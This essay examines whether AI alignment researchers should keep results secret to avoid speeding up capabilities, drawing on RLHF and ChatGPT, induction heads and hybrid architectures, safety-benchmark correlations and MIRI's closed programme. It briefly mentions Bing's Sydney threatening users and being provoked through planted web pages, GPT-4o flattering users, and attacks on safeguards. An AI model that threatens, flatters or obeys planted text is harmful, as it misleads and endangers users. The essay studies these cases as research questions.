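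Even secrecy about rivals' progress isn't clearly good. Gan cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The 2013 model may differ because its teams choose their safety level only once, whereas firms that can watch each other over time can see whether a rival has slowed down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that position matters, since falling behind pushed participants towards unsafe choices more than their own attitude to risk did.

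*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models how the race between developers interacts with the progress of alignment research. It starts from a proposal that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in September 2026 to slow capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is above that threshold.

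Under one pattern of behaviour in the model, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause unless they are too far above the threshold, in which case both race.

This pattern would undo much of the reason for withholding. Once the leader is waiting for the threshold to rise, it can advance on average only as fast as alignment research does. If secrecy slowed alignment research by 10% and the leader stayed the same distance from the threshold, the leader would also slow by 10%, and the danger would not change. Spillover would hardly matter, because the leader would already be moving more slowly than it could. Relative speed matters most when developers don't wait. Slower alignment research then leaves them further above the threshold,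 unless secrecy slows them at least as much.

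## How much alignment research speeds up capabilities

Christiano guessed that alignment researchers advance capabilities about a tenth as much by accident as they would if they were trying to, and at that rate complete secrecy is rarely worthwhile. Others have guessed figures ten or a hundred times higher. Actual cases are a better guide than these guesses, but there are few of them. People who worry about spillover nearly always cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first. Their other main example is a study of how language models copy earlier text. Academics used that study to design faster models.

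### What RLHF added to language models

Given a question, a newly trained language model may answer it or may add four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To fix this, developers usually start by having people write good answers, which the model learns to imitate. RLHF comes next, and trains the model further on people's choices between its answers. The scoring model, usually called a reward model, learns to give every answer a score r, so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is:

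P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

An answer that scores two points more than another should win 88% of the time.

Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for safety reasons. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he explains that he wanted a foundation for more ambitious schemes, in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. The OpenAI team finished a first version for language models in 2019, and a follow-up made the method look ready for products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

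The critic who valued ChatGPT's effect at $10 billion thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users rather than serve software developers, and made it very easy to try. The public also hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good dialogues would have caused much the same stir.

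Two earlier OpenAI models provide an imperfect test of how much RLHF helps. One, text-davinci-002, learned by imitating answers that human reviewers had rated highest, while text-davinci-003 also went through RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. A reader who had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 found it unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Neither observation is conclusive, because OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data. The comparison also doesn't show the full effect of human feedback, because text-davinci-002 was already trained on answers selected by human ratings, which some people also call RLHF. If the closest substitute for RLHF was a simpler way of using the same human judgements, OpenAI could have made much of the same progress without the full method.

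The critic found stronger evidence in Sydney, the Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened some of its first users in early 2023. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and the critic considered the result commercially useless. But the claim about its training was a guess. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself far more than older models trained without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant pages to provoke it.

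One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and more to prevent bad ones. This seems the best reading of the evidence, because it would explain why side-by-side comparisons showed modest gains while a company worried about its reputation might find the method indispensable. If so, RLHF increased models' commercial appeal more than their intelligence.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the size of the effect than their first exchange suggested. The critic defined AI investment broadly, putting it at $200–500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had increased investment by that much, and guessed that the increase would bring AGI one or two weeks closer. Counting all of ChatGPT's effects, he thought that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated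 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and that ChatGPT might have set off a race between Microsoft and Google. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early training of language models, had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

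Christiano also argued that somebody would have developed RLHF once it was worth money. He believed that ChatGPT came from the team of John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3's success. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued for it. Better evidence for Christiano's claim would be an RLHF team with no ties to OpenAI's alignment researchers. Anthropic had an RLHF team early, but many of its staff came from OpenAI.

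Another reader argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF did no good if others would have developed it anyway, and did net harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most science only makes things happen sooner, and that this matters a lot. He is right, but the same reasoning applies to the harm. If RLHF arrived two years early, it gave alignment researchers two more years to study its failures and companies two more years to profit from it. Both effects are smaller because others could have invented RLHF, but that doesn't determine which is larger.

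Developers still use RLHF, but as one step among several. NVIDIA released a reward model for RLHF with the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The company also trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, covering coding, reasoning and safety in a single stage, and then had it learn from more than ten specialised teacher models.

### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

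Nearly all large language models are built around the Transformer, whose central mechanism, attention, compares each token (a word or part of one) with every earlier token. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by updating a fixed-size summary of the text after each token. The summary after token i is xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ, where uᵢ represents the new token and training sets the matrices A and B. The computation these models need grows roughly in proportion to the text's length, but in 2022 they were still worse than Transformers at language.

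A clue to the reason came from Anthropic's earlier research on induction heads, the parts of a Transformer that look for a previous occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", an induction head predicts "Okafor" after the next "Mrs". The researchers argued that this mechanism explains most of a Transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

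Fu, Dao and colleagues borrowed two tests from this line of work in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). In the induction head test, a small model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and has to recall which number goes with "a". The table gives the scores of two older state space designs, attention, and H3, which Fu and colleagues designed to pass the tests.

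| Design | Score on the induction head test | Score on associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D (older) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The older designs apparently couldn't remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens far apart. H3 has one component that stores recent tokens and another that can store a token for the rest of the text. The model compares tokens by multiplying the components' outputs by other signals from the text.

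Fu and colleagues then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. The older designs scored 24.9 and 24.0, H3 scored 21.0 and a Transformer scored 20.6. Hybrids with two attention layers did best, scoring 19.6 with H3 and 19.8 with Gated State Spaces. So the ideas from interpretability lowered perplexity by three points in a model without attention but by only 0.2 in a hybrid, the kind of model companies later built.

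*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) made the tests, which it describes as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", harder and used them to design a successor, Hyena. With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation, and on sequences of 64,000 tokens it ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) started from H3's structure and made the rule for updating the summary depend on the token being read, so that the model could keep or discard information depending on the token. The paper also used the induction head test to show what the older designs lacked. A Mamba model with three billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size.

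In 2023 alignment researchers could still reply that no design with roots in interpretability had proved itself in a large model. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, recalls in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* (March 2026) that the early Mamba and StripedHyena models were hard to implement, did less well when scaled up, and did not catch on. But by the time he wrote, hybrids seemed to be spreading rapidly across models with downloadable weights. Nemotron 3 and IBM's Granite 4 use Mamba layers, while Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear use a newer recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet. NVIDIA has since scaled its hybrid to 550 billion parameters in Nemotron 3 Ultra and kept the approach in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

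NVIDIA found that Nemotron 3 Ultra generated text up to 5.9 times as fast as other open models of similar accuracy, but interpretability research contributed little to that speedup. The 5.9 figure is relative to GLM-5.1, and Nemotron was only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen 3.5, another hybrid. Nemotron also gains speed by predicting several tokens at once, and NVIDIA ran it on different software from the other models. Lambert's colleagues found that hybrids with a later version of Mamba scaled worse than a plain Transformer. Their Gated DeltaNet hybrid scaled better than either and made Olmo about twice as efficient to train.

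Adoption is also incomplete. *Qwen3.5*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 as using other ways to reduce the computation that attention requires. The makers of the leading closed models don't publish their designs. Lambert put the chance that at least one of the three main closed models has recurrent layers at about 50%, and called this a total guess.

Still, interpretability research has contributed something to large models. It supplied a useful diagnosis, though the designs that followed took about three years and a lot of unrelated engineering to become common. Fu and colleagues might have reached the same diagnosis without Anthropic's work, because associative recall was an older test and existing state space models already did poorly on it. Withholding the research might have delayed H3 by some months, but probably not by years.

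### Whether analysis usually leads to better models

Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that interpretability research has often led to better models, as it did with H3. In his earliest example, from 2013, Zeiler and Fergus identified which parts of an image a network relied on and used what they learned to build a record-setting image classifier. More recently, researchers noticed that vision Transformers were using some of their inputs as storage, and improved the models by adding spare inputs, called register tokens, for that purpose. Others studied how Transformers represent word order and found schemes that helped make today's very long inputs possible.

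Potts was defending interpretability against colleagues who consider it useless, so he had reason to count examples generously. He includes informal analysis by engineers who would never call themselves interpretability researchers. Few of his examples came from people working on alignment, which weakens the case for withholding research. If capabilities researchers routinely analyse their own models, they will keep finding such improvements whether or not alignment researchers publish.

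Potts's judgement about safety is less favourable to publication. He hoped that interpretability would make AI safer in the long run, but in August 2025 he couldn't name a case where it had. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, traced the causes informally, and fixed them by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the network. A field that often improves models but seldom makes them safer would contribute little to alignment relative to capabilities, even if its spillover into capabilities were small.

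Some alignment researchers think interpretability should focus on narrow questions, such as what a model values and how to change it. They expect broad study of how Transformers work, the kind that led to the discovery of induction heads, to produce mostly findings that help capabilities, because those are easier to find. Others reply that narrow studies help only with problems people already know about.

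### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured more systematically how closely safety benchmark scores track general capabilities. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's scores into a single capabilities score, using the weights that best separate the models (the first principal component). This score accounted for 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

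The twelve ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with ability about as strongly is hard to tell apart from another ability test. Ren and colleagues called a correlation below 40% low. For the benchmarks selected below, a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
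| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Is as confident as it should be | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
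| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated strongly with capabilities. They warn that companies can therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

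These figures compare different models, so they don't measure spillover, which is what happens to a model's abilities when a researcher improves its safety. Larger models may do better on TruthfulQA even if a technique that makes one model more truthful does nothing for its mathematics. Similarly, the Brier score, a common measure of how well a model judges its own certainty, correlates with accuracy at 95.5% across chat models, but Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration properly when comparing techniques on a single model.

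The correlations are better evidence of how much alignment research is needed than of how much it speeds up capabilities. If models become more truthful as they grow, research that makes them truthful a year earlier adds little to safety, and even a slight boost to capabilities might outweigh that benefit. Work on sycophancy looks much better, because sycophancy increased with capability among these models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have changed their training since, so anyone choosing a project now would want new figures.

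Ren and colleagues also found that people can't reliably guess which benchmarks track capabilities. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both machine ethics benchmarks with plausible links to safety, but ETHICS scores rise with capabilities while MACHIAVELLI scores fall. This is a problem for Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to sort results by type before publishing, because researchers who misjudge whole areas will probably misjudge single papers too.

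### What withholding a paper would block

Alignment research can help capabilities by giving developers a technique they can use directly, improving their understanding of how models work, or making a product easier to sell. Withholding a paper has a different effect in each case.

A technique is the simplest case. If its inventor works at a university or a small nonprofit, secrecy keeps it from everyone else until someone finds it independently. A frontier company that hides its own technique from competitors can still use it. If OpenAI's alignment team had published nothing about RLHF, OpenAI would still have had the method, the engineers and the idea of using the method in a chatbot.

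Secrecy is most effective at slowing capabilities gains that come from improved understanding. Fu and colleagues, who were mostly at Stanford, could see only the research Anthropic published. They are a good example of the pioneers Byrnes worries about, since they searched the interpretability literature for help with a problem that few others were working on. But withholding such findings also hampers alignment research, because other alignment researchers build on them.

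When alignment research makes a product easier to sell, withholding the paper does almost nothing to slow capabilities. Investors and rival companies could see from ChatGPT itself that people wanted an obedient chatbot. According to one estimate, it reached 100 million monthly users within two months. Only withholding the product could have kept them from seeing this demand. Christiano thought critics should target companies' deliberate efforts to create excitement about their systems, not the safety research that made those systems usable. He praised Anthropic for building a similar assistant much earlier and using it quietly for research, although showing it off would have helped the company raise money.

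If the critic is right about RLHF, most of the known spillover came from sales, which publication rules don't affect. A researcher who accepts the critic's whole argument therefore has a better reason to leave a frontier company or oppose a product launch than to stop publishing.

### Whether a few results do most of the damage

The average effect of alignment research on capabilities would be misleading if one result in a thousand caused nearly all the spillover. The dispute over RLHF gives some idea of how large the error could be. Christiano's guesses imply that all safety researchers together speed up capabilities by at most 1%, or about three weeks over the six years from the start of his RLHF work in 2017 to the debate in early 2023. The critic estimates that RLHF alone sped them up by at least four to eight weeks, which would exceed Christiano's limit for the whole field.

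But even the critic's figure is only 1.3% to 2.6% of those six years. If RLHF accounted for nearly all the spillover, complete secrecy would have helped only if it slowed alignment research by less than that and somehow stopped OpenAI from using its own method. With ten capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher, the figure corresponds to a b of roughly 0.13 to 0.26, while the break-even value for a 10% slowdown of alignment research is 1.1. The critic said "at least", so the effect could be larger, and a race between Microsoft and Google could have consequences that a count of weeks doesn't capture. Still, the effect would have to be several times larger than the critic's estimate to justify withholding everything.

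The alignment community would lose far less by withholding only the rare dangerous results, if researchers could recognise them. Some people did recognise the danger of RLHF. The critic recalls arguing for two years before ChatGPT that the method was removing an obstacle to selling language models. Christiano answered, as the critic admittedly may misremember, that if this were true, more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. Anyone who accepted this reasonable-sounding argument would have had to dismiss almost any neglected idea, including the good ones.

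It was much harder to foresee that research on induction heads would advance capabilities. An explanation of how existing models copy names from earlier in a text doesn't seem likely to help anyone build a faster model, and it did so only because a few people with a particular problem read it. A careful reviewer would have been more likely to flag RLHF, even though OpenAI could have used RLHF whatever the reviewer decided. Secrecy could have kept the induction heads research from the people who used it.

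## What secrecy costs the smaller group

Withholding the research on induction heads would also have kept it from the alignment researchers who built on it. In the break-even condition, d measures the total effect of such losses as the fraction by which secrecy slows alignment research. Greenblatt assumed d was 50%. MIRI expected secrecy to speed up its own work, which would make d negative. Nobody has measured d directly, so any estimate has to combine an account of how secrecy does damage, the record of one closed research programme, and measurements from other sciences.

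### How secrecy slows a small field

The most obvious drawback is duplicated work. MIRI's Rob Bensinger shared the 2018 policy on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). One reader, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI system does, thought the policy might be justified but said it would be frustrating to spend years rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

Duplication does more harm in a small field. Suppose alignment has 20 promising approaches and ten research groups, and each group picks an approach at random because it can't see what the others are doing. On average they would cover 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about eight approaches, whereas ten groups that read each other's work could cover ten. Secrecy reduces their coverage by a fifth. A hundred groups choosing at random would duplicate a lot of work but still cover almost all 20 approaches. Small groups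 could avoid most of the loss by announcing their topics and withholding only their results, though Conjecture's policy forbids staff even to reveal an interest in certain methods.

Secrecy also lets errors go uncorrected. Another of Bensinger's readers quoted a description of NASA having three teams write the same software independently and using the majority result. If each team has a 30% chance of overlooking a fatal flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three overlook it is under 3%. This works only if somebody compares the results. The same reader thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimisation" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Whether or not the reader was right, the criticism concerned the programme's central concept, and MIRI heard it because it had described the programme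 in public. Such criticism matters more in alignment because, as Chan pointed out, many of its ideas have no benchmark to test them against.

A third reader worried that secrecy would hurt recruitment. Many of the people who will make the important discoveries may still be students, and they read an institute's work to see whether it suits them. By the time they join, they have been thinking about its problems for years. The reader suggested posting even rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe. If secrecy reduced the growth of technical safety staff from 21% a year to 18%, the loss would compound, leaving the field 12% smaller after five years than it would otherwise have been. Frontier companies rely less on publications to recruit, because they can offer high salaries and famous products.

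Finally, researchers may avoid useful topics out of fear. In a reply to Byrnes, *I Would Have Solved Alignment* suggests some psychological reasons why this caution goes too far. People fear making things worse more than they value making them better, and they feel more responsible for what they do than for what they leave undone. Fear also makes a vague harm seem more likely than an equally vague benefit. These biases affect alignment researchers most, because few capabilities researchers worry about speeding up AI. In a speciality as small as agent foundations, which has eight people at active organisations, a topic can go unstudied because two or three researchers are nervous about it.

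### The outcome of MIRI's closed programme

MIRI's experience is the nearest thing to a test. In 2017 it began looking for foundations for AI that wouldn't depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that engineers use to train neural networks. In November 2018 it began keeping most of its research private by default, partly to avoid helping capabilities research and partly to let its staff think freely. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) predicted "a significant net speed-up to our research progress".

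MIRI wanted to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. In its review of 2018, it reported three hires and expected to reach six to eight. Secrecy explains little of that early shortfall, because MIRI didn't announce its secrecy policy until the end of November. Interest had been rising until then. More than 170 people applied for 30 places on that summer's fellowship programme, up from 50 applicants for 20 places the year before.

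Despite fears, secrecy mostly did not drive donors away. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists about $6.4 million in support that year and slightly over $7.4 million in spending, roughly twice what MIRI spent in 2018. MIRI held no formal fundraiser after 2019, partly because of major support in 2020 and 2021. But more than two thirds of the 2020 money came from one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, which had already funded MIRI before the policy. A new group with no published work could hardly count on similar support.

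MIRI still published some of its research. Scott Garrabrant, who led its agent foundations research, had predicted how much progress its public work would make in 2018 in five categories, and MIRI later published his scores. On a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress, he had predicted a total of 12 across the five categories and awarded 8. MIRI warned that these scores didn't measure its overall progress, because it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected. It then stopped making such predictions because it couldn't tell what it would disclose, and outsiders lost one of their few ways of checking on the institute.

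In later years MIRI published work on agency and on how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be wrong, but it said its public output did not represent its research as a whole. Its reports on the closed programme were brief. MIRI described progress in 2018 as steady and significant, though slower than it wanted. In December 2019 it still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

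A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep it as their main focus. One reason was that it was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory, and he didn't mention secrecy. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a search for "new angles of attack". MIRI supported the old programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, then made policy and communications its priorities in 2023. It said in explanation that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI".

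The failure of MIRI's secret research programme is disappointing for anyone who expected secrecy to speed up research, but it is very weak evidence that secrecy caused the failure. Suppose a programme this ambitious fails 90% of the time in the open and 95% of the time in secret. Failure is then only 1.06 times as likely under secrecy, so it should hardly change anyone's mind about whether secrecy was to blame. MIRI was betting against the methods that were then transforming AI, and it also saw little promise in most of the approaches that other groups were publishing. Axios reported that Jack Clark had hoped the policy would produce data on what happens when an organisation stops sharing its research. It produced little, because outsiders can't examine the work and judge what went wrong.

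MIRI's experience would understate d even if someone could work out how much MIRI lost through secrecy, because MIRI could still read everything other alignment researchers published. If every group withheld its results, each would also lose what it now learns from the others. MIRI included the loss to other researchers in its 2018 list of secrecy's drawbacks, but said this was the only one that didn't worry it much. It may be the largest drawback for the field as a whole.

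### A later team at MIRI

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes Thomas Kwa regretting MIRI's caution, but he was describing a different project. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a LessWrong conversation, he recalls working from September 2022 on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. Kwa thought the team had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security).

Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because they were close to capabilities insights, and the ideas he did share could leave the group only with his approval. Members were free to share their own ideas, but the purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so they had trouble telling which ideas were their own. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about where each part came from, which Kwa says strongly discouraged sharing. When the team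 did talk to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier.

Kwa thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, and he would have preferred to work in public and go private only once the results became impressive. Wentworth's critic would answer that most of the dangerous material might already be public by that point.

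His colleague Jeremy Gillen, by contrast, found the rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. But Gillen also called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and guessed that poor communication between Soares and the team had made it about half as fast. Secrecy may have contributed to that, since Soares was withholding the ideas the team was trying to understand. There were also other causes: the team was inexperienced, it met Soares for only one week in about six, and Soares said he had reluctantly agreed to mentor it. The clearest harm from secrecy here was that criticism came late, and at least one researcher lost months of work as a result.

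### Restricted access in genetics

In genetics, restrictions on the use of gene data reduced later scientific research and product development by 20 to 30%, according to *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, by the economist Heidi Williams (2012). Around 2000, the public Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, were both sequencing human genes. When Celera sequenced a gene first, it held intellectual property rights over the data until the public project sequenced the same gene, which took up to two years. After that, anyone could use the data. The paper used these differences between genes to estimate how the restrictions affected later work.

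Williams also concluded that even after Celera's short-term rights ended, research on its genes remained behind where it would have been if the data had always been public. This weakens the case for MIRI's idea of withholding results now and releasing the harmless ones later, because a late release may not recover all the progress lost to the delay.

*Of Mice and Academics*, by Fiona Murray and colleagues, studies a change in the opposite direction. In the late 1990s, agreements between the US National Institutes of Health and the chemical company DuPont made it easier for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. The paper compares later citations of the papers describing those mice with citations of papers on mice that the agreements didn't cover. Easier access led to more follow-on research, much of it from people who hadn't worked with the mice before and who took the research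 in new directions. A trusted circle would lose this kind of contribution, because it can't invite people it doesn't yet know are interested in the subject.

Neither study measures secrecy. Geneticists knew that Celera's genes existed and could buy access to its data, but a researcher can't buy a result they have never heard of, which suggests that secrecy does more damage than Celera did. On the other hand, Williams measured the loss for particular genes, and a scientist who avoided one gene could study another, so genetics as a whole probably lost less than 20 to 30%. An alignment researcher who can't build on a hidden result will also find something else to work on. A half-formed theory of optimisation may also be useful to only a few people, whereas a gene sequence is useful to any geneticist.

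### How much researchers need outside judgement

If a good alignment researcher could reliably tell good work from bad, secrecy would let fewer errors through. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this for research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

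Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement between people from different pairs was 49%, so talking to a partner didn't by itself bring anyone closer to the other pair. Agreement reached 68% only when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion.

Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one such confident researcher had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal 60% of the time. For now, it is a poor substitute for a colleague, but a better model would be valuable to a closed team because it could criticise the team's work without anyone outside seeing it.

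The 53% figure allows a rough estimate of how much extra reviewers help. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 53% when p is about 62%. A majority of three such researchers would be right 68% of the time, and a majority of 11 would be right 80% of the time. Colleagues who have worked together and held the same theory for years tend to make the same mistakes, so a closed team would gain less from adding members than this estimate suggests.

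In 17% of the disagreements in the discussion transcripts, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another reader can correct both problems. A further 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, which an experiment might settle but another opinion probably wouldn't.

The study measures agreement, and a majority of experts can be wrong. It also covers short proposals, which are harder to judge than finished experiments. Its results support showing work to several people outside the team, but they don't show that everybody needs to see it. Those outsiders could be a dozen reviewers who promise confidentiality.

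### Whether closed groups think better

MIRI's staff reported that they thought more freely in private, and there is some historical support for this. MIRI pointed out that people working alone or far from their colleagues have often done the early work in a science, perhaps because they didn't have to keep translating new ideas into the terms everyone else used. It also noted that many start-up founders find it easier to concentrate when they work in secret.

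Ben Pace, another of Bensinger's readers, quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked alone from 1945 to 1948 and said those years gave him confidence in his own judgement. Grothendieck thought that more brilliant contemporaries had achieved less because they stayed within the limits of what their circle took for granted. Pace concluded that MIRI's policy was sensible for research but very bad for building a field. Isolation made Grothendieck a better mathematician, but he also spent much of those years working out a theory of measurement and integration that Henri Lebesgue had already published four decades earlier.

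These examples mostly show the value of being left alone, which doesn't require permanent secrecy. During the pandemic, some of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in rural areas. According to MIRI, research felt faster there and people changed course more readily, most significantly by giving up on the closed programme. They had worked under the same secrecy rules in Berkeley, so the rules can't explain the improvement. A group that keeps its discussions private for six months and then publishes what seems safe could get most of the benefit of being left alone. It would lose only the part that depends on researchers knowing that an idea will probably never become public.

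### An estimate of the slowdown

The table gives estimates of d for a field in which every organisation withholds all its results from the others but shares them internally. The figure for the fall in follow-on work comes from Williams, and the high figure for recruitment comes from the five-year calculation above. The other inputs are guesses.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
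| Share of progress that builds on other groups' recent results | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Fall in that part of the work | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Loss from slower recruitment | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Loss from duplicated work and uncaught errors | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Gain from thinking in private | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Resulting slowdown (d) | 5.5% | 19% | 39% |

In the middle column, for example, follow-on work reduces progress by 25% of 60%, or 15%. The field then advances at 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 1.05, or about 81%, of its normal speed. A reasonable range for d is therefore 5 to 40%, and my best guess is 20%. Greenblatt's 50% is above this range, but it could be right if individual researchers followed Leake's advice and kept their ideas even from colleagues. Under the middle column's assumptions, d would be negative, as MIRI hoped, only if the gain from thinking in private exceeded about 30%, and nobody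 has shown an effect that large.

Withholding only a few results slows the field much less if they contain little of the value that other groups would have gained. If they contain a tenth of it, and the losses shrink in proportion, the best guess for the slowdown falls from 20% to 2%. But a few results may contain much of the value. Wentworth expects the theories most useful for capabilities to be among the most useful for alignment too, and Byrnes warns that the unpublished part may be essential. If one result in fifty contained half the value, withholding it would slow the field by about 10%.

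## How long a withheld idea stays secret

Even when secrecy does little harm to the alignment community, it helps only if it keeps an idea from capabilities researchers long enough to matter. It stops working once one of them finds the idea independently or someone leaks it.

### Who is looking for the idea

A rough model shows how long rediscovery might take. The arithmetic is original to this reference. Suppose N people could find an idea, and each finds it at a rate of r per year, independently of the others. The expected wait until someone finds it is:

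1/(N × r)

If 600 people, roughly the technical alignment community, would need five years on average to find the idea, then r, the rate at which each person finds it, is 1/3,000 per year. At that rate, 30,000 equally well-placed people would need about five weeks on average. But if only 300 of them work on anything close to the idea, the average wait is ten years.

Withholding an idea therefore delays others most when the capabilities community isn't looking for it. Companies pay many people to look for cheaper ways to train models, so hiding such a method may gain only weeks, while hiding an unusual theory could gain years. Byrnes worries about theoretical neuroscience for this reason. He thinks a few obscure researchers there may be working out pieces of a recipe for AGI, though their models don't yet do anything impressive.

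How long other alignment researchers must wait for a withheld idea depends on whether the next person to find it publishes it. If a capabilities researcher finds the idea after five weeks and publishes it, everyone has it. If the researcher's company keeps it secret, alignment researchers elsewhere may still need years to find it, and withholding would have given the larger community a long lead.

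Secretive companies also won't all find the idea at the same time. If each of four companies would need two years on average, the first finds it after six months on average and the last after just over four years. Which company is likely to be last matters to anyone who shares Leake's fear of a single careless developer.

### Waiting for somebody else to publish

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Byrnes defends his rule of withholding an idea that AGI requires until someone else publishes it. The rule depends on others rediscovering the idea. Other safety researchers sometimes ask him how he expects AGI to work, saying the answer would help their research. He declines, reasoning that his opinions are either wrong or likely to speed up AGI.

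He imagines that "Secret Knowledge X" is a key ingredient of AGI and would also let a colleague work out "Alignment Idea Y". He says somebody will publish X sooner or later, and the colleague can start on Y then. Until then, there is plenty of other alignment work to do, including planning for each possible answer. If DeepMind finds X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can work on Y, and the company can go more slowly because its competitors don't have X.

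The rule works well if X is what holds AGI back. Suppose that once X is public, Y takes three years and AGI takes four, and that withholding X delays its publication by three years. If the finder publishes now, Y is ready in year three and AGI arrives in year four. If the finder waits, Y is ready in year six and AGI arrives in year seven. Y is ready a year before AGI in both cases, but waiting gives all other alignment work three more years.

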